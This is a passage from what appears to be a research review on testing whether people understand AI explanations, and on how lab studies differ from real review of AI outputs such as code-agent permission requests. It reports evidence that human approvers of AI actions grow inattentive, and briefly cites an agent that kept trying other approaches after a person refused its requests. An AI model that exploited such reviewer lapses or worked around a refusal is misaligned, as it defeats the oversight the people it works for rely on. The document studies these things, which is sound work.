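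Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether AI explanations produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the default risk and an explanation that shaded each detail red or blue according to how much it had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding of the model several times. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of different kinds of information, and 7 meant knowing the effect of particular values and how they interact. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online on their own.

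| Average rating after… | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing the model's estimates only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place the model's estimate for a loan request in one of five bands, and two asked which of three requests the model considered most or least risky. Online participants got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had felt that the explanations helped, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations.

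Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of how well they understood when a moderator was present, as it had in 2002. It made little difference online, where people spent about seven minutes writing instead of eleven. Taking the test didn't lower ratings in either group. People got most of the questions wrong but stayed about as confident as before until they saw their results. A loan officer usually gets no such results after approving a loan.

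The final drop in self-rated understanding is weaker evidence of an illusion than it looks, because almost anyone would lower their rating after learning they got three out of eight. The test also required more knowledge than most participants had claimed. A rating of 4 meant roughly knowing that credit history matters more than education, and someone can know that and still put a request in the wrong band.

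Novices' satisfaction ratings may be more misleading than experts'. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. If this holds generally, a bank that asks its officers to rate explanations would get the least reliable answers from those who most need help.

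### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can satisfy people without giving them any information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people accepted uninformative excuses for a request when the inconvenience was small. Researchers call such explanations placebic.

Shymanski and colleagues tested explanations on a task that few people can do unaided, which is choosing the age to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Starting later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. The researchers recruited 189 people online and divided them equally into three groups. In ten practice scenarios, everyone chose an age and then saw the best answer from a benefits calculator. One group saw nothing more. Another also got an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The third got a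 useful explanation, for example that the person was likely to live long and so should file later to raise the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

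People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had received empty ones (p = .0025). Compared with people who had received no explanation, they earned significantly larger bonuses (p = .036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = .073).

The two groups that received explanations were almost equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them. Their ratings differed by 0.04 standard deviations, and the researchers narrowly ruled out a gap of half a point on the 7-point scale (p = .048). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings can't show whether an explanation is useful or empty.

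However, two of the three statements behind this rating were about whether people enjoyed the agent or the collaboration, and it isn't surprising that enjoyment doesn't track learning. A separate set of statements, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better", is closer to felt understanding. On these, the useful explanations rated 0.30 standard deviations higher. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data couldn't rule out a meaningful one. The study clearly shows that people can enjoy an empty explanation as much as a useful one, but it leaves open whether they can tell which one taught them something.

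People who rated the explanations as more helpful made smaller errors (r = −0.32), so the ratings account for about 10% of the variation in errors. Even this may overstate how well people can judge their own understanding. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer before they filled in the survey, so they may have based their ratings on those results.

### Trusting the AI without being able to predict it

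A rating isn't the only way to find out what people believe about an AI. Researchers can also observe whether they rely on it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did this because they considered rating scales unreliable. They recruited 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses, with the help of a model that saw ten facts about each house. They randomly assigned people to one of four groups, which got no explanation, feature attributions, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one set of changes that would have lowered the model's valuation by a fixed amount, such as a living area 20 square metres smaller. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each change, such as 15 to 25 square metres. (These figures are invented.)

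Each participant went through three rounds. In the first, they saw the model's valuation and the explanation for each of 20 houses, then estimated the true price. In the second, they saw only the facts about each of 20 houses and estimated both the true price and the model's valuation. In the third, they chose whether they or the model should make the estimate for each of 30 houses, with a chance of a gift card that depended on accuracy.

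In the first round, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the last round, they also chose the model significantly more often when they could see all ten facts. But in the second round, no group was significantly better than another at predicting the model's valuations or the true prices. People with interval counterfactuals trusted the model more without showing that they could predict it better.

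Röber and colleagues describe the smaller errors in the first round as better "model understanding". This interpretation has a construct validity problem, because participants could reduce their errors just by moving their estimates closer to the valuation on the screen. The model explained about 77% of the variation in prices, and people who made their own estimates in the last round tended to do worse than the model. Deferring to the model was therefore sensible on average, but a person can do that without understanding how it works. The claim that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations is also too strong, since the differences between types of explanation weren't significant.

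### High scores without understanding

People can score well by copying the AI if the test shows its output. They can also score well by luck. Someone guessing at random in the lending test by Chromik and colleagues would get at least three answers right, and so beat the average participant, about 28% of the time. Adding questions would solve this, but the other ways of passing without understanding are harder to prevent.

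People bring their own knowledge to these tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted people's incomes or classified biographies, with an AI's prediction and explanation shown for each case. They identified three ways in which participants used their own beliefs, or "intuition", to overrule the AI. A loan officer could use all three on the baker's file. She may ignore the rejection because she is sure he can repay. She may see from the explanation that the model relied on something irrelevant. Or she may reason that the model probably handles unusual businesses badly.

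Only the second of these depends on what the explanation contains, but a study that counts overturned errors scores all three the same. Random assignment keeps such beliefs from favouring one large group over another, but it doesn't make one officer's high score evidence that she understood the explanation.

Researchers can keep prior beliefs from affecting the results by using tasks about which nobody has any, such as the wiggly lines of Baer and colleagues. But if Chen, Feng and colleagues are right that explanations help people find errors only when they know the subject, such a task may make an explanation look useless when an experienced officer could have used it. Chen, Liao and colleagues found hints that some explanations work better with people's intuition. Participants overrelied on the AI less when they saw two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer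 for each, than when they saw feature attributions. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of 26 mostly technical people, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual.

People can also pass by spotting a surface cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test but has little to do with what the test is meant to measure. A bank might plant errors in old loan files by typing in new figures, and an officer might notice that the altered figures lack a thousands separator. She could then catch every planted error without learning anything that would help her catch a real one. Experimenters can introduce such cues by choosing errors of one type. In the food experiments described next, the simulated AI's errors came from mistaking one food for another, so the explanation could always expose them. It would not expose the error if an AI recognised the food but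 miscalculated its fat content.

### When an easier test gives a different answer

Forward simulation is a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the one researchers care about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on a proxy task carry over to the task it stands in for. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four supposedly similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

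In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people decided for themselves whether the meal's fat content was over the threshold. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation with one type of explanation in the first half of the session and the other type in the second half. The rest got a recommendation alone or no help.

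| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicted the AI's output equally well with either explanation, so their proxy-task scores did not indicate that they would catch more errors with one than with the other. Their preferences reversed between the tasks, and in the real task they preferred the ingredient lists, with which they caught fewer errors. They also rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about equally for both types, despite the 15-point difference in how often they overruled wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same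 main results.

They suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making a real decision could ignore them. This fits a further small study in which 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking through the decision made them more attentive.

These experiments were small, with each person seeing only three wrong recommendations per type of explanation. The two tasks also differed in more than one way, since only the proxy task revealed the true fat content, so the results don't show that prediction tests always mislead. But a bank that chose its explanations using such a test would have had no reason to prefer the type that helped people catch errors.

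### Understanding an explanation and misunderstanding the model

A person can also understand an explanation and still be wrong about the model because the explanation is wrong. Suppose the bank's software names credit history as the main reason for rejecting the baker, but the model in fact relied on his postcode. An officer who understands the explanation will predict that four more years of credit history would have changed the decision. When the model rejects him again, she loses a mark. If the test instead asks what the explanation gave as the main reason, she gets full marks but still has a false belief about the model. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to misunderstand a system and trust it without good reason. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model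 almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who read more into it than it contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a curve showing how one applicant's score would change as a single detail varied. The researchers asked four questions about each explanation, including some that the explanation couldn't answer.

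Participants mostly read the stated information correctly. When an explanation lacked something they wanted, they usually made an assumption without noticing that it was missing. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which detail mattered most, though the curves don't measure importance. Four saw in the feature attribution that a detail had counted against the applicant and concluded that they could tell how changing it would affect the score, but an attribution describes only how the present value counted. Showing all three explanations at once didn't reliably correct these mistakes, because participants tended to pick a favourite and treat the others as confirmation.

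Xuan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. The explanation did not contain the answer to six of the ten test questions, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who had seen only the explanation with a brief note, those shown attributions gave that response 28.7% of the time, and those shown curves 16.4%. On the questions that the attributions did answer, the attribution group was right 67.6% of the time. A test with only those questions would have suggested that most people understood.

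Another group practised with a chatbot that told them when their question went beyond the explanation, explained why, and showed them a different explanation that could answer it. In the test, which they took without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions for attributions and 60.6% for curves. They may have partly learned to answer "cannot tell" more readily, but that would not explain why they also did better on the answerable questions.

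People who had used the chatbot were more accurate on attributions overall (76.0%, compared with 49.3% for people without it), but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. A version of the chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, without offering another explanation, made people rate the attributions as less detailed. In a related finding from an earlier experiment, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people thought an explanation was easy when they understood what it stated but misread what it left out.

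### How each measure can mislead

| Measure | What it can show | How people pass without understanding | How people fail despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well people feel they understand | They enjoy the tool or have just had good results | They know enough to see what they are missing |
| Forward simulation | Whether people can predict the model | They judge each case on its merits and the model is usually right | The explanation they understood was unfaithful |
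| Counterfactual simulation | Whether people know which changes would alter an output | They answer "same as before" when most changes have no effect | The model gives different answers from one run to the next |
| Decision accuracy with AI | Whether the person and the AI decide well together | They copy an accurate AI | They reject a verdict for its bad reasoning, and it happens to be right |
| Finding errors | Whether people can tell wrong outputs from right ones | They spot a cue that only the test's errors have | They lack the time or the document they need to check |
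| Questions about the explanation | Whether people read it correctly, including its limits | They repeat its wording | They answer from their knowledge of the subject |
| Explaining in their own words | Whether people can state the reasons | They paraphrase a fluent text | They have a skill they can't describe |

### Would several tests or a stricter definition solve the problem?

Since every measure has a different weakness, researchers could use several and trust the result only when the measures agree. Shymanski and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues both recommend adding tests of performance to ratings. The benefit depends on whether the weaknesses are separate. Suppose an officer who understands nothing has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If her chances on three tests are independent, she will pass all three only 2.7% of the time. But if she passes because of twenty years in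 lending, the same experience will help her judge verdicts, find errors and predict a model that is usually right, and her chance of passing all three may still be close to 30%. Requiring officers to pass every test also fails more of those who do understand. An officer with a 90% chance on each test would pass all three only 73% of the time if the chances are independent.

It is better to combine tests that require different kinds of knowledge. Hase and Bansal's balanced prediction test requires knowledge of the model, while an error-finding test mainly requires knowledge of lending, so the two results together show which kind an officer has.

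A more radical reply is that understanding, on a strict version of the abilities view, is nothing more than being able to do certain things, so there is no hidden state for a test to miss. Some people in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the AI well but named the wrong rule. On this view, their wrong answer would count only against their ability to explain the AI.

Defining understanding as a set of abilities makes the question clearer, but researchers still have to ask whether a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a light switch to contrast functional understanding, which is enough to use something, with structural understanding of how and why it works. Someone who knows only that the switch turns on the light can operate it, while someone who knows about circuits can apply that knowledge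 to other devices. Both would pass a test of turning on the light. Even a strict defender of the abilities view would have to test other cases to tell them apart, and the results would depend on which cases were chosen. A person could also pass by copying the AI or guessing well, without having the ability.

The strict view also has to specify which ability matters, because people can have one without another. For example, people who saw a model's formula predicted its outputs best but corrected its worst mistakes less. Approval requires the ability to judge the verdict, and an officer's lending experience is part of that ability. A bank that wants to know whether she can judge verdicts should therefore not try to exclude her experience. If the bank wants to claim that the explanation gave her this ability, it has to subtract what she could have done without the explanation.

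## How does a laboratory study differ from a reviewer's real work?

Suppose the bank has a good test of whether officers can judge verdicts, and officers who see the bank's explanations score higher. They took the test in one afternoon, on old applications, and nobody's loan depended on their answers. Whether the result would hold in their daily work is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding carries over to other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists common threats to it in AI research, including samples chosen for convenience, short artificial tasks and systems that change quickly. It advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

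### How often the AI is wrong

Experiments often use error rates between 20% and 50%. In the experiment on used-car prices, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the listings, and in the last of the Microsoft studies of agents, half the outputs were wrong. At much lower error rates, many participants would see no mistakes. If a model made one mistake in 200 verdicts and each officer saw 40 verdicts chosen at random, about 82% of the officers would never see a mistake (0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82).

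Some systems in daily use are wrong as often as that, but others are wrong far less often, and this affects how often a reviewer's objections are correct. In the earlier example, the officers who saw only verdicts flagged 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| Per 1,000 verdicts | One in 5 wrong | One in 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 200 | 5 |
| Wrong verdicts flagged | 60 | 1.5 |
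| Right verdicts flagged | 80 | 99.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 43% | 1.5% |
| Flags for each error caught | 2.3 | 67 |

The officers are equally skilled in both columns. If following up a flag takes ten minutes, the bank spends about 23 minutes for each error caught in the first column and about 11 hours in the second. When errors are rare, an error remains unlikely even after a very good check finds a problem. In the invented example where officers compared the income figure with the bank statements, a mismatch raised the chance of an error from 20% to 86%. If the chance starts at one in 200, the same mismatch raises it to about 11%.

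Rare errors also change how suspicious an officer should be. By the formula given earlier, the officers' cutoff does the least expected harm when one verdict in five is wrong and a missed error is about twice as bad as a needless override. When one verdict in 200 is wrong, the same cutoff does the least expected harm only if a missed error is about 100 times as bad.

Overall accuracy becomes almost useless as a measure when errors are rare. The bank's explanations led officers to accept nearly every verdict, and raised accuracy by 2.4 points when one verdict in five was wrong. If one in 200 were wrong, the explanations would raise accuracy by 7.9 points, even though officers would let nine errors in ten through.

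### The low-prevalence effect

The table assumes that officers flag the same shares of right and wrong verdicts however rare the errors are. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, suggests that these shares would change. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* traces this research to a contrast between screening, which finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North America, and standard laboratory tasks, which contain a target on half or all of the trials.

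When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) describe the explanation that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. In signal detection terms, the cutoff rises while d′, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stays about the same.

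The closest comparison of laboratory and working conditions comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the additions over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

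The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were somewhat rarer in the clinic (20%, compared with 27%), though the difference could be due to chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a cutoff of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the gap in d′ could also be due to chance, so the radiologists may have changed only their cutoff.

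Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but people may look harder when they know a researcher will mark their answers, whatever the stakes. The ideal experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would require thousands of normal images.

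Nobody in these experiments was reviewing an AI's verdict. The mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection software, but Evans and colleagues did not vary the marks. The participants also searched images, which a loan officer does not do, so applying the effect to her is an inference. It is plausible because people generally need stronger evidence for a rare event, which is often sensible.

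Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, re-analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If people judge independently, a majority vote reduces errors when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and increases them when each is more likely to be wrong. In less extreme conditions, voting did reduce the students' errors. A bank could instead investigate whenever any one of several officers objects, which would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

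Other remedies mostly move the cutoff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried helped people find more rare targets. That remedy, short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change significantly.

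### Who takes part

Many participants in these studies are online workers or students. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, argues that studies with crowd workers give only a general idea of how people make decisions with AI, and that researchers should also test people who do the job. It adds that about a third of the studies it examined used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

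Expertise can change the result, as Vaccaro and colleagues found for AI assistance in general. An explanation that doesn't help an online worker might help an experienced officer, who knows what a baker's accounts normally look like. But expertise doesn't protect people from every problem in this report. The radiologists in the mammogram study had between 5 and 30 years of experience, and they still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. The 457 clinicians in the trial with a deliberately biased model made wrong diagnoses by following it.

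### What they stand to lose

A participant who approves a bad loan in an experiment loses, at most, a small bonus. Higher stakes can make people more careful. In the last experiment by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers reminded of the task's medical importance missed fewer cancers than those who got no reminder. Monetary rewards have also reduced the low-prevalence effect, as in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Laboratory studies might therefore underestimate how carefully people review when the outcome matters.

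A survey of programmers suggests the opposite. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their use of AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on the developer's computer. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to report often approving at least one kind of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none).

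These self-reports don't show that knowing the risks makes people careless. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more. But the link with awareness of incidents remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. High stakes at least don't guarantee close attention once approving has become routine.

### Volume and time pressure

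An experiment usually gives people a few dozen outputs to review, whereas many reviewers at work keep receiving new ones. The most recent evidence again comes from the surveys of programmers. Programmers review one another's work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that normally take effect after someone approves them. AI agents now write many pull requests.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Of these developers, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. For each problem, many more developers said it had become more common since AI began writing code than said it had become rarer. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush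 "want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who used AI to help them review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

Both surveys rely on what developers report, so they don't measure what developers miss. Only about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable answers, and the most frustrated may have been the most likely to reply. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and did not aim for a representative sample. But they cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks, so the effect that developers describe is credible.

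More time alone may not be enough. Kunar and colleagues report that slowing people down deliberately did little to reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Volume may also change what reviewers do. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. An experiment that counts the faulty lines people find would then measure work that many reviewers say they do less of.

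### Months of approving

A single session can't show what happens to a reviewer who has already approved hundreds of similar outputs. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the remaining reviews, people mostly left comments without deciding. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

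Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were becoming habituated, meaning that they inspected less because earlier approvals had gone well. They argue that reviewers whose trust was growing for good reason would have approved more without inspecting less closely or commenting less. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads better code just as carefully will find less to comment on and approve more of it. The companies updated their agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that better code explains the change.

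Another study of public projects seems to contradict these results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for code written by humans. Both findings could be true, because teams may have started to review more agent-written code while experienced reviewers commented less on each piece.

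A decline can also appear within a single session. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, where one permission request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

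Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, part of the decline could also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Still, the design is closer to real working conditions than most experiments in this report, because each tester saw one bad request among many harmless ones.

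Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. We can't tell from this rate alone how carefully they review requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them if one in 200 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

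In real work, requests may also be approved automatically or give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. It might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

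### Being watched and being able to refuse

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and most suppose that their answers will be marked. This probably makes them more attentive, which may be one reason the radiologists found more cancers in the laboratory. People who know they are being studied aren't always vigilant, though. Anthropic's testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what, and most approved the dangerous command.

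In an experiment, rejecting an output has no consequences for the participant. At work, a refusal can hold up a colleague, add to the reviewer's own queue or need someone else's consent. One developer told Newman and colleagues that performance reviews might give more weight to numbers such as merging three pull requests a week. A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, an interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. This evidence is thin, but a study that only counts rejections can't detect the problem.

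The best-known field study of people overruling an AI is more encouraging. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of an algorithm's risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also check the score against the caller's account.

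### A system that changes after the study

Researchers study one version of a system, and the developer may replace that version before the results are published. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of its automated check with OpenAI's equivalent, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, and Anthropic noted that this could change them.

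An update can also make a reviewer's experience misleading. Suppose the bank's officers have learned to distrust rejections that cite a self-employed applicant's irregular income, because the model often gets these wrong. If the bank retrains the model and fixes the problem, officers who keep the habit will start to overturn correct rejections. Their scores in a study done before the update would still show them as skilled reviewers.

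### What reviewers say they want before approving

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written code. Their answers are also self-reports.

| Share of respondents | Code by humans | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
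| Would block approval if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause a review because ownership of the code was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were less likely to treat automated tests as sufficient evidence when AI had written the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which apparently draws on the same respondents, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers wanted small changes, reasons that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code later. Reviewers did not reject AI-written code on principle.

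More than half of these practitioners say they would be satisfied by working through the important cases themselves, which is closer to testing their understanding than to reading an explanation. Their answers don't show whether they do this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of them also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Developers who carefully review the finished code could still miss an action such as deleting a file, because it may leave no trace there.

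### The case for the laboratory

None of the field evidence in this section compares working reviewers who saw explanations with others who didn't. The mammogram study was about the rarity of cancers, the child-welfare study was about an algorithm's scores, and the code review records show what people did with agents' work, regardless of any explanation that came with it. These studies can show whether people catch errors in practice, but not whether an explanation would have helped them. The evidence on explanations comes mostly from experiments, some of them with professionals.

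The main reason to accept an artificial setting is that it allows random assignment. In real use, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or habits. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning people to a mode at random.

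Experimenters also know which outputs are wrong. Records of real work seldom include this, and researchers may then get opposite answers from the same data. When Agarwal and colleagues compared how often agent-written and human-written code received an independent review, the answer depended on whether they counted the developer who had instructed the agent as a reviewer or as the author, and either choice is defensible.

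Evans and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting cases with known answers into real work. To insert just 100 mammograms, they had to invent patient names and records and make sure that none of the inserted cases led to an official report.

### When a result should carry over

An explanation that fails in the laboratory should also fail at work if the cause of the failure is present there too. If officers can't find errors when one verdict in four is wrong, a researcher is watching and there is no queue, they are unlikely to do better when one in 200 is wrong and the queue is long. Success in the laboratory is therefore a minimum requirement for an explanation. If clinicians can't learn from a heatmap why the model went wrong during a study, they won't be able to on a busy ward.

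The bar can be unfair when participants lack something that real reviewers have. An officer at the bank can phone the baker, ask for a missing statement or consult a colleague. Online participants can't do this, and they may not know enough about lending to use the explanation.

Positive laboratory results need more caution, especially if the explanation only changed how readily people object. Suppose it makes officers more suspicious, so they flag 50% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%, and 22% of right ones instead of 10%, which leaves their d′ almost unchanged. Suppose too that a missed error is five times as bad as a needless override. If one in five verdicts is wrong, then per 1,000 verdicts officers catch 40 more errors and make 96 more needless overrides, a clear gain (40 × 5 = 200, against 96). If one in 200 is wrong, they catch one more error and make about 119 more needless overrides,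 a clear loss. An explanation that raises d′ is more likely to help in real work, because it can help however rare errors are.

How much an explanation helps also depends on whether people use it at work as they did in the experiment. Suppose reading an explanation raises the share of errors that officers catch by 20 percentage points, and everyone in the laboratory reads it because there is little else to do. If officers at work read one explanation in four, and are no more likely to read it when the verdict is wrong, the gain falls to 5 points.

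## Can a test before approval show that this reviewer understands this output?

Suppose the vendor of the bank's software has a sound study in which officers who saw explanations caught more wrong verdicts. The baker complains about his rejection, and the bank's auditor wants to know whether the officer who confirmed it understood the verdict. The study supports the claim that explanations help officers on average. But the auditor would need evidence that this officer is competent to review this model's verdicts and that she understood this particular one when she confirmed it.

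### From the average to one officer

In the invented study from the first section, officers with explanations overturned 58% of the wrong verdicts and officers without them overturned 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gain of 8 points could mean that every officer gains 8 points, that 40% gain 20 points and the rest gain nothing, or that 60% gain 20 points and 40% lose 10. We can't tell which by comparing averages, because each officer was in only one group and nobody saw how she would have done in the other. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, scores split into a high cluster and a low one, and almost no one scored near the average.

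If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer who saw no explanations would have about a 39% chance of outscoring one who saw them. Some of the 20-point spread within each group is luck, because each score is based on only ten wrong verdicts. Even after allowing for that, the true catch rates of officers with explanations would range from about a third to more than four fifths, so the bank learns little about an officer's catch rate from the fact that she saw explanations.

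Testing the officer herself is better, but a good score doesn't show that she understands the baker's file. Suppose she catches 90% of wrong verdicts. If one wrong verdict in ten concerns a self-employed applicant like the baker, she could get that score by missing all of those and catching the rest. A reviewer who scores poorly, on the other hand, may understand the baker's case well because she phoned him and went through his accounts.

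To show that an officer understood one output, the bank therefore needs evidence about that output, from around the time she approved it. The most obvious way to get it is to ask her questions before the approval takes effect.

### What a short quiz can show

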